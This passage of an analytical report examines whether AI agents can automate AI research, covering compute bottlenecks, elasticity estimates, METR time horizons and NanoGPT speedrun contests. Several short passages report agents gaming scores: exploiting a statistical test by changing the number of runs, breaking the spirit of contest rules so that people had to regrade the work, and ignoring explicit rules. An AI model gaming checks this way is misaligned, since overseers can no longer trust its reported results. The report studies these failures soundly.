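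Training data also leave out much of what experienced staff know. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of the day on problems in large computing clusters that a typical research paper would never mention. Another thought that researchers need to write new code themselves, because keeping track of the decisions helps them diagnose problems later. An agent that forgets the implementation between sessions would lose that understanding.

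Agents have three partial substitutes for experience:

- A long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, lets an agent read the project's code and past results before it acts.
- An agent can keep notes and read them again later, or use notes from other agents.
- The company can retrain the model on records of its own research. Every copy then gains the experience at once, whereas a human expert's knowledge may leave with the expert.

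An agent that has information doesn't always use it well. Another of Owen's interviewees argued in 2024 that the ability to process more text is separate from the ability to use it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could check their budget and the time at any moment, but they spent less than half the budget and finished early with papers that fell short of their own standards. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore. Longer notes alone would not have fixed these mistakes.

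Retraining changes the model itself, but how much it helps depends on sample efficiency, the model's ability to learn from limited data. A person may learn a lasting lesson from one failed experiment, but if a model needs hundreds of similar failures, a company will struggle to teach it about a problem that comes up once a year.

The lack of accumulated experience is a more serious obstacle to running a research programme than to completing a task of a few days, where the relevant history can fit in an agent's notes. Better software or a new training method could remove this obstacle quite suddenly. Toner and colleagues found few existing measures of progress on this problem.

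### The last few per cent

As a system's failures become rarer, its developers have fewer to learn from. If it fails only once in 10,000 attempts, each remaining failure may also have a different cause. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra describes a related argument of Narayanan's that self-driving cars have to encounter failures under real conditions before they can learn from them. Developers must therefore wait for the data, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

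In research, the last few per cent of tasks may also keep changing. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of high-quality environments for reinforcement learning, which AI companies did not recognise as important until they turned out to be useful. If progress keeps creating needs of this kind, agents that learn every current research task will still have new ones to learn next year.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from Amdahl's law that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the work agents can do would produce only a small overall gain. The size of the gain depends on how much of the work agents can't speed up. If they made 90% of a project a hundred times faster, the whole project would go about nine times as fast, though they would not have replaced the team.

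People who expect rapid progress reply that once agents do everything else, a company can put its researchers and computing power into automating what remains. Progress in coding offers some support for this. In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks by itself. About a year later, agents were doing all the engineering for research projects. However, in measurements from August 2026, Anthropic found no fully autonomous part of its research and development, so some human work remained even where AI was doing most of it.

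### Why the same evidence supports both sides

The CSET workshop lasted a day and a half and included people from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. They describe four of these pictures:

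| Picture | How research develops | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI multiplies productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000, and the gains compound | Almost nothing in the end |
| Fizzle | AI automates more and more, but each round yields too little to keep the gains compounding | Less and less, while AI's abilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some activities, and the rest hold back the pace | Stay closely involved |
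| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring contributions that AI cannot yet make | Remain central |

The view that agents lack research judgement fits both the Amdahl's law picture and the expanding pie, which differ over how fast progress will be. Very fast progress would therefore not by itself show that agents had acquired judgement or that researchers would soon be unnecessary.

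Both groups made assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. At the time, for instance, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that performance would jump once developers improved it.

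A rise in the share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. The fast group assumes that each automated task speeds up the automation of the next. People in the slow group assume that the tasks AI has taken over are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress only means that researchers reach the harder ones sooner. In Owen's earlier interviews, the two pessimists similarly doubted that agents would speed up research much even if they could pass the proposed tests, so a pass would probably not have changed their minds.

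Evidence about judgement may also come late. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks on a ladder, from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warn that there may be little evidence about them until shortly before full automation. As a partial workaround, they suggest tracking how quickly agents climb the lower rungs. This works only if the higher rungs are harder versions of the lower ones, which many sceptics dispute.

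Information from inside AI companies could better distinguish the two views. If managers come to trust agents' judgement, more of the company's computing power should go to experiments that agents designed. If the expanding pie view is right, researchers should keep moving into new kinds of work that agents cannot do. Toner and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of information, but outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

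## The view that AI researchers would still wait for computing power and experiments

Even AI agents with excellent research judgement would have to test their ideas, which takes computing power, data and time. If a company gained the equivalent of 10,000 new researchers overnight, it would still have the same number of chips. People who stress this limit expect the resulting speed-up in research to be much smaller than the increase in researchers.

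This view is compatible with agents replacing whole research teams. It is about how much faster research would then go, and therefore how quickly the first automated researchers would produce better ones.

### Work that stays at the old speed

Suppose that agents do 80% of a project's work twenty times as fast as people did, while people do the remaining 20% at the old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days of human work and four days of agents' work. By Amdahl's law, the overall gain is

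1 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 1 / 0.24 ≈ 4.2 times.

Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 5 times.

Once agents did all the work, people would no longer hold up the project, but training runs still would. The five-person post-training project might go through six rounds, each with three weeks of work followed by a one-week training run whose result determines what to try next. Agents working twenty times as fast would cut the 18 weeks of work to less than one, but the six weeks of training would remain. The project would take about seven weeks instead of 24, which is about 3.5 times as fast.

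Extra agents could launch more runs at once if they had the chips, but they could not plan the second round of experiments before the first had finished. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation, and note that in many fields even top experts cannot solve a problem by thinking alone. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

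### How well labour can stand in for computing power

Amdahl's law treats the parts of a project as fixed. In practice, a team with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run, and a team with many can try things without much thought. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. A common one is

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

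Here Y is research output, L is research labour (people or agents), K is the computing power available for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. The exponent r sets the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about s% more computing power per researcher.

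The table shows how output changes when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. Labour, computing power and output all start at 1, and a is 0.5.

| Elasticity s | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

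When s is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K). With ten times the labour and K still at 1, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As labour keeps growing, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero, and output approaches a ceiling of 1/0.5 = 2. Output has a ceiling whenever s is below 1, because r is then negative and L^r shrinks as L grows. Only more computing power can raise the ceiling. If s is 1 or more, output keeps rising with labour, though more slowly than labour itself.

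Two features of AI companies further limit how much agents could add to research. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of spending on AI research goes on computing power. If labour's weight is one-third instead of one-half, ten times the labour multiplies output by only 1.4 when s is 0.5, 2.2 when it is 1 and 3.0 when it is 2. Agents also need chips to run. If a company gave half its research chips to agents, it would halve the computing power left for experiments, and so halve any ceiling on research output.

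In the rest of the economy, s is usually below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which disputes the bottleneck argument, reports that economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15. If those values applied to AI research, unlimited labour could make it about 2 to 100 times as fast. One study of US manufacturing put s at about 0.7, which implies a maximum speed-up of five or six times.

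Forethought objects that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. In the table, doubling labour raises output by 33% if s is 0.5 and by 46% if s is 2, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. With a thousand times the labour, output is 2 times its original level if s is 0.5 and 266 times if s is 2.

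### Estimates for AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of the elasticity for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while wages did not, so they could measure how strongly companies shifted from people to computing power.

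Whitfill and Wu's baseline version measures computing power in raw units. It gives an estimate of 2.58 for s, the elasticity of substitution, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes. But models have grown, and researchers may learn little about a very large model from an experiment on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments, those close in size to a company's largest training runs. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper. In this version, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

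With equal weights in the production function, ten times the labour would raise output about 4.6 times according to the baseline estimate, and not at all if s is zero. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Data or method | s, raw computing power | s, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
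| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for near-frontier experiments, where every estimate is close to zero or negative, but less so for raw computing power. The estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, although a very high one. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1, but its margin of error is wide enough to include values below 1.

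The data behind both versions are weak. The headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company was using. They also assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025.

Whitfill and Wu's figures for research computing are their roughest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research computing differently.

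The method uses only changes over time, so the elasticity would be affected if the ratio of research to training computing drifted, but not if the ratio used were wrong by the same factor everywhere. The problem is most serious for the near-frontier version, where assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

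Newer work has not settled the question. The September 2026 paper by Whitfill, Wu, Cunningham and others, nine in all, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. For an October forecast in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) borrowed an elasticity of 0.61 from an existing economic model, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and did not estimate it from AI companies' data. The figure describes how well research tasks can substitute for one another.

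Better data would have to come from the AI companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also randomly varying the amount of labour, perhaps using agents instead of people to save money. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers would struggle to tell a 33% gain from a 46% gain, so asking about ten or a hundred times the labour would be more informative, though it is unclear whether anyone could answer. The companies could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the cost of running agents.

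### Whether agents could get more from the same chips

People who doubt the bottleneck argument say that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Forethought expects abundant automated labour to design better tests, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early. If better judgement raises the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to one in five, the same chips yield twice as many improvements. There is a little evidence that AI can make such judgements. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks.

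Agents can also make the computing itself more efficient, though the gain depends on how much waste remains. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found improvements that cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%. This is far smaller than the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's training-speed test. Some of these gains also have a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

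Better algorithms may offer larger savings. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models. Forethought argues that this undermines the bottleneck argument, in which the supply of experiments is fixed. But companies tend to use the savings to train more capable models, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not increase.

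Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. If such experiments were the constraint, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is the best evidence against the near-frontier version of the view, but it is not decisive, because research staff and total computing power grew rapidly over the same years and may have made up for the drop in near-frontier experiments.

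The replies also assume that what works in a small experiment will work in a large one. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a case in which researchers compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design. In a very small training run of 10^15 operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With thirty times as much computing power, it was 26 times as efficient. The trend implies an advantage of more than 20,000 times at the scale of recent large models, though this figure is much less certain than the first two because it extends the trend across five orders of magnitude. An agent limited to small runs would have seen that the transformer was better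 but not how much better, and might have preferred another idea with a larger gain at small scale.

Cunningham and colleagues note that some progress may have depended on scale because companies expected ever larger training runs and looked for algorithms suited to them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have looked for other improvements.

Forethought also argues that economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but an elasticity estimated from headcounts cannot measure the effect of better researchers.

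Overall, Forethought thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts s between about 0.83 and 1. Any ceiling would then be at least 30 times the present speed, and limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration. Forethought still gives only a 10% to 40% chance of an extreme acceleration, which it defines as software improvements equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training computing in under a year, without new hardware.

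### Data as a separate limit

Better data may explain much of the progress that people usually credit to algorithms. Epoch AI points to the move from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models. In one early case, researchers trained a small model, DistilBERT, to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% as much computing power to train.

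Computers can generate some of this material, but other data come from people or from events in the world. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research skills, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of research efforts at once, take real-world experience to learn. A shortage of such experience would delay the development of automated researchers, whereas a shortage of chips would mainly limit what they could do once developed.

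Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less data as well as less computing power. Agents might remove the data limit by finding a way of learning that needs far fewer examples, but they would have to find it with the data and chips they already had. Outside AI, the data often come from slow laboratory experiments, which better software cannot always replace.

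### Ideas get harder to find

Even with enough chips, a larger research workforce may face diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across several industries, products and companies. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the researchers' estimate that research productivity in the chip industry falls by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity wherever they looked, and growth continued because research effort rose fast enough to offset it.

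One objection is that "harder" is the wrong word. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds far more components than the first did. Each researcher may therefore add more than before in absolute terms. But a company still needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

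AI research may work the same way. Tadepalli notes that researchers can remove duplicated text from training data, or correct the balance between model size and amount of data, only once. He and other economists describe the pattern with this equation:

growth rate of A = δR^λ / A^β

A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or how many times technology doubles when total research effort doubles.

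Suppose the returns are exactly 1, A measures software efficiency, and a company increases its research effort tenfold, once. Progress speeds up at first, but returns to its old speed by the time the company's software is ten times as efficient. It then keeps slowing unless effort rises again. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has been tripling every year, so a tenfold gain is about two years of progress at the usual rate. A one-off replacement of human teams with a larger automated workforce would therefore speed up progress only temporarily.

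An automated workforce could grow, however, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more agents, which improve the software further. This loop can keep accelerating without new chips or people if the returns to research are above 1, but it slows down if they are below 1. In figures collected by Tadepalli, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. But those estimates assume that labour alone drives research. Ho and Whitfill calculate that the returns fall by a factor of three if labour and computing power have an elasticity of substitution of 1 and computing power accounts for two-thirds of spending, which would reduce the estimates to about 0.4 and 0.6.

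In his own model, Tadepalli separates two ways AI can improve. Agents can learn to do more kinds of research task, or they can do more work per chip on the tasks they already do. He finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both. If agents only learn new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and if they only become more efficient, the tasks left to people hold back the rest.

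Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Each has to exceed 1, so the efficiency estimate is barely high enough, and its range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. His model counts only the computing power that runs agents. It leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or for training new models, either of which would make an acceleration harder to sustain.

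Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for progress to keep accelerating, each new model would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for every point it gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate of the actual figure from the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9% a point. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each additional point has recently raised productivity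 by more than the one before.

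## Does success on automatically scored tasks carry over to research?

Most measures of AI progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, come from scored tasks. People who expect automated researchers by 2028 think the rapid progress on these tasks will carry over to whole research projects, while sceptics think it applies mainly to engineering.

### How METR measures a time horizon

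METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It gives software and machine-learning tasks to skilled workers who know the field but not the particular project, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt the same tasks. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down in an S shape, to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

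P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. If h is 10 hours and b is 0.86, the model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of 20-hour tasks. Its horizon would be 10 hours at 50% success but two hours at 80%. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works.

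*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Some came from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of software and machine-learning problems, and others were shorter tasks for measuring models from before 2023. In January 2026, METR (2026) added more tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

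The models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure them well. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the collection had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long these would take people. The best models also solved nearly all the tasks, which made them hard to tell apart.

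On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports these figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The doubling time was previously about four months, so the trend shows no sign of slowing.

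Measuring such horizons is expensive. If METR wanted three people to complete each of 20 week-long tasks, it would have to pay for 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one person does in a year. The models' horizons might double once or twice more before the results were in.

### How far to trust the numbers

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculates both after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would change the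 date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. When ErnestScribbler took these attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%, so METR may be understating what models can do. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

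*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend. The assumption matters when there are few long tasks, because one extra success can add hours to a model's time horizon. But it does not determine how soon a better model appears or how many more tasks that model solves, so it cannot produce the whole trend.

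In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) relaxed a related assumption, that tasks get steadily harder for AI with every doubling of the time they take humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while tasks longer than that got steadily harder. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look more impressive than it was, but it matters less for the latest models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

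Models may also have seen some of the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that nearly two-thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of this, and that solutions to about a third appear in models' training data. It describes METR's methods for timing people as a worse problem. METR's January recalculation only partly answers such criticism. It shows that the horizons did not depend on the exact choice of tasks, but the added tasks could have similar faults.

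### Horizons inside companies

The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their own agents. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

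Naam estimated the longer horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of taking them from METR's tests, and this adds a source of error. METR also uses times from people who are new to each project. An employee who knows the code may finish the same job much sooner, which alone would make an agent's horizon look shorter inside a company.

The 80% threshold may also exaggerate the gap because some tasks in a company are impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses. In the earlier example, the model had a 10-hour horizon at 50% success and a two-hour horizon at 80%. If one task in ten were impossible whatever its length, the 50% horizon would fall to 7.7 hours and the 80% horizon to about 53 minutes. If one in five were impossible, the model could not reach 80% success at any length.

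These problems could explain part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, results on scored tasks will be a poor guide both to how well AI systems do real work and to how fast they improve at it.

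### A contest to train a small model

Long experiments on a single problem show how agents get their scores. The best-known problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. In a separate track, they try to use as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model after each step) and a few related settings.

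Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at the optimiser track by 18 models in August 2026. Each agent received a set of rules, eight powerful chips and a training program that needed 3,290 steps. The agents had no internet access. The rules stated that a better method existed but did not describe it. The best human entry, which the contest had not yet formally accepted, needed 2,600 steps.

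To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from starting points it could not change. Prime Intellect required the average result to be slightly better than the official target, so that a method no better than the old one would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. It introduced these rules because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the statistical test by changing the number of runs. In the August contest, hundreds of automated checks found no cheating.

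The score is the share of the 690 steps between the starting program and the human record that an agent managed to remove:

| Model | Share after 24 hours | Final share | Length of best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
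| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Small differences in the table mean little. Two attempts by the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps (about 8 percentage points) apart, more than the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that stage. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts with each model and continued only the most promising, so the final figures describe a good attempt rather than an average one.

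None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Almost all found the same useful ideas, which resembled ones in published papers, but the better agents did more with them. Weaker agents rejected an idea after one unlucky run or blamed the idea for a crash they had caused. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own programming errors.

Stronger agents repeated borderline experiments and returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the method. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Kimi K3 removed two parts of its own record-setting method after a later change made them unnecessary. It also improved one of the optimiser's calculations in a small simulation, found that this made real training slightly worse, and revised its explanation. Much of this is good experimental practice that would also be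 useful on problems without an automatic score.

### Why another test gave a much lower figure

In May 2026, the AI company Intology ran a similar test, NanoGPT-Bench, with earlier agents. According to Prime Intellect, those agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. Fable 5's 82% came three months later, but several things had changed between the tests, so the large increase may not all be due to better agents.

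The choice of model accounts for much of the difference. GPT-5.5 recovered only 8% in Prime Intellect's contest, close to Intology's result. Time also mattered. Intology gave each agent about 2.7 days, while Fable 5's attempt lasted more than three times as long, and half of its improvement came after the first day. Prime Intellect also reported the best of several attempts.

The percentages also have different denominators. One is a share of five months of human progress, and the other is a share of the gap between a chosen starting program and the best human entry in the optimiser track. Removing 82% of the steps in that gap is not necessarily 82% of the work, because the last few improvements may have taken people longer than all the earlier ones.

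Newer models may also have been trained on more of the relevant research, because, as Prime Intellect notes, the models' training data ended at different dates. That would help an agent in real research too, but it would make the result weaker evidence that the agent could find something nobody had published.

An earlier contest shows how much agents can gain from other people's work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the optimiser track for about two weeks. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. Prime Intellect suspected that the agents had relied too heavily on other contestants' entries, and partly for that reason it cut off internet access in August. GPT-5.5's best result was then 3,234 steps, but it also had much less time, so the lack of internet access can't explain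 the whole difference.

### Shallow and deep improvements

The economist Tom Cunningham compares this kind of work to picking apples. A new model quickly picks the apples on the lower branches, but each further apple takes more effort. At some point it becomes cheaper to pay people to look for the next improvement. A better model can then reach higher branches, and a human discovery may add new branches.

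An agent may achieve as much as one person does in a week, but two agents will therefore achieve less than two people if both agents are looking for the same easy improvements. Cunningham very loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by about a month of professional effort before they got stuck. That would be a useful start on the 30 person-months of work in the five-person post-training project.

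The speedrun records show the difference between shallow and deep improvements. In October 2024, a human contestant introduced Muon, an optimiser based on original mathematical work, which cut training time by 21%. In January 2026, another person contributed a new form of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. By April 2026, the contest had credited four records to AI agents, and the two that Cunningham describes were much smaller gains. One replaced slow loops with faster library functions and saved about 1.2%. The other combined two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%.

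The August contest partly fits this pattern. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on its first day and only about 37 a day after that, but it was still making progress in its second week. It cut the number of steps by 17% by using known ideas well, so an agent can make a large improvement without a deep new idea. The saving was close to Muon's, though Muon's was in time rather than steps.

Deep improvements matter more for later work than speedups to one program's code. Muon went on to help train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, which are among the larger language models (METR, 2026). A faster loop in one training program may be useless in another. Prime Intellect says methods from its contest may not work at larger scale, and it could not tell whether the lack of new ideas came from the models or from the contest. If only steps count toward the score, an agent has no reason to prefer an elegant new method to several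 small adjustments.

METR has proposed measuring agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to get more improvement for the money than agents do. For the speedrun, METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. On that estimate, an agent with a budget of $10,000 would need to find about a 4% improvement to match people. Unlike a time horizon, the expenditure horizon includes the cost of failed experiments.

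### What carries over and what does not

An agent can get an excellent score on a research problem with a method that may not work elsewhere. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues tested this in the Anthropic experiment on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. If the weak model were right 60% of the time, and the strong model 80% of the time after training on correct answers, closing 23% of the gap, as the human researchers did, would give an accuracy of 64.6%. The agents closed 97% of the gap, which would give 79.4%. They had almost solved the problem as the score defined it, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. In 800 hours of trial and error, agents have many chances to find methods that suit one set of models and data. A researcher would want to know why a method worked before relying on it elsewhere, but the agents' score did not depend on explaining this.

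Agents can also raise a score in ways the task's designers did not intend. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train an image classifier faster, Fable found a real improvement but also broke the spirit of the rules. People had to regrade its work.

The November update tested work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require deciding what counts as good work, which is part of research judgement.

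METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A doubling time can't be calculated from a change in verbal grade, so nobody can yet say whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their coding.

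### How much of AI development has a known score

Agents that are good only at scored tasks could still greatly speed up AI research if most of it consisted of such tasks. Much of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, has a natural score. Developers can measure how well the model predicts text it was not trained on and how much computing power it needed to reach that level. METR points out that the work in the speedrun, such as changing the model's design, improving the optimiser and writing faster code for the chips, resembles real pretraining research.

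Automatically scored tasks differ from research mainly in how much compute each attempt takes. In May, Prime Intellect's two agents completed about 10,000 training runs in 14,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4 chip-hours each. Eight chips would finish such a run in about ten minutes. A company can't train a leading model thousands of times, so it has to judge from small experiments which few ideas will still work at full scale.

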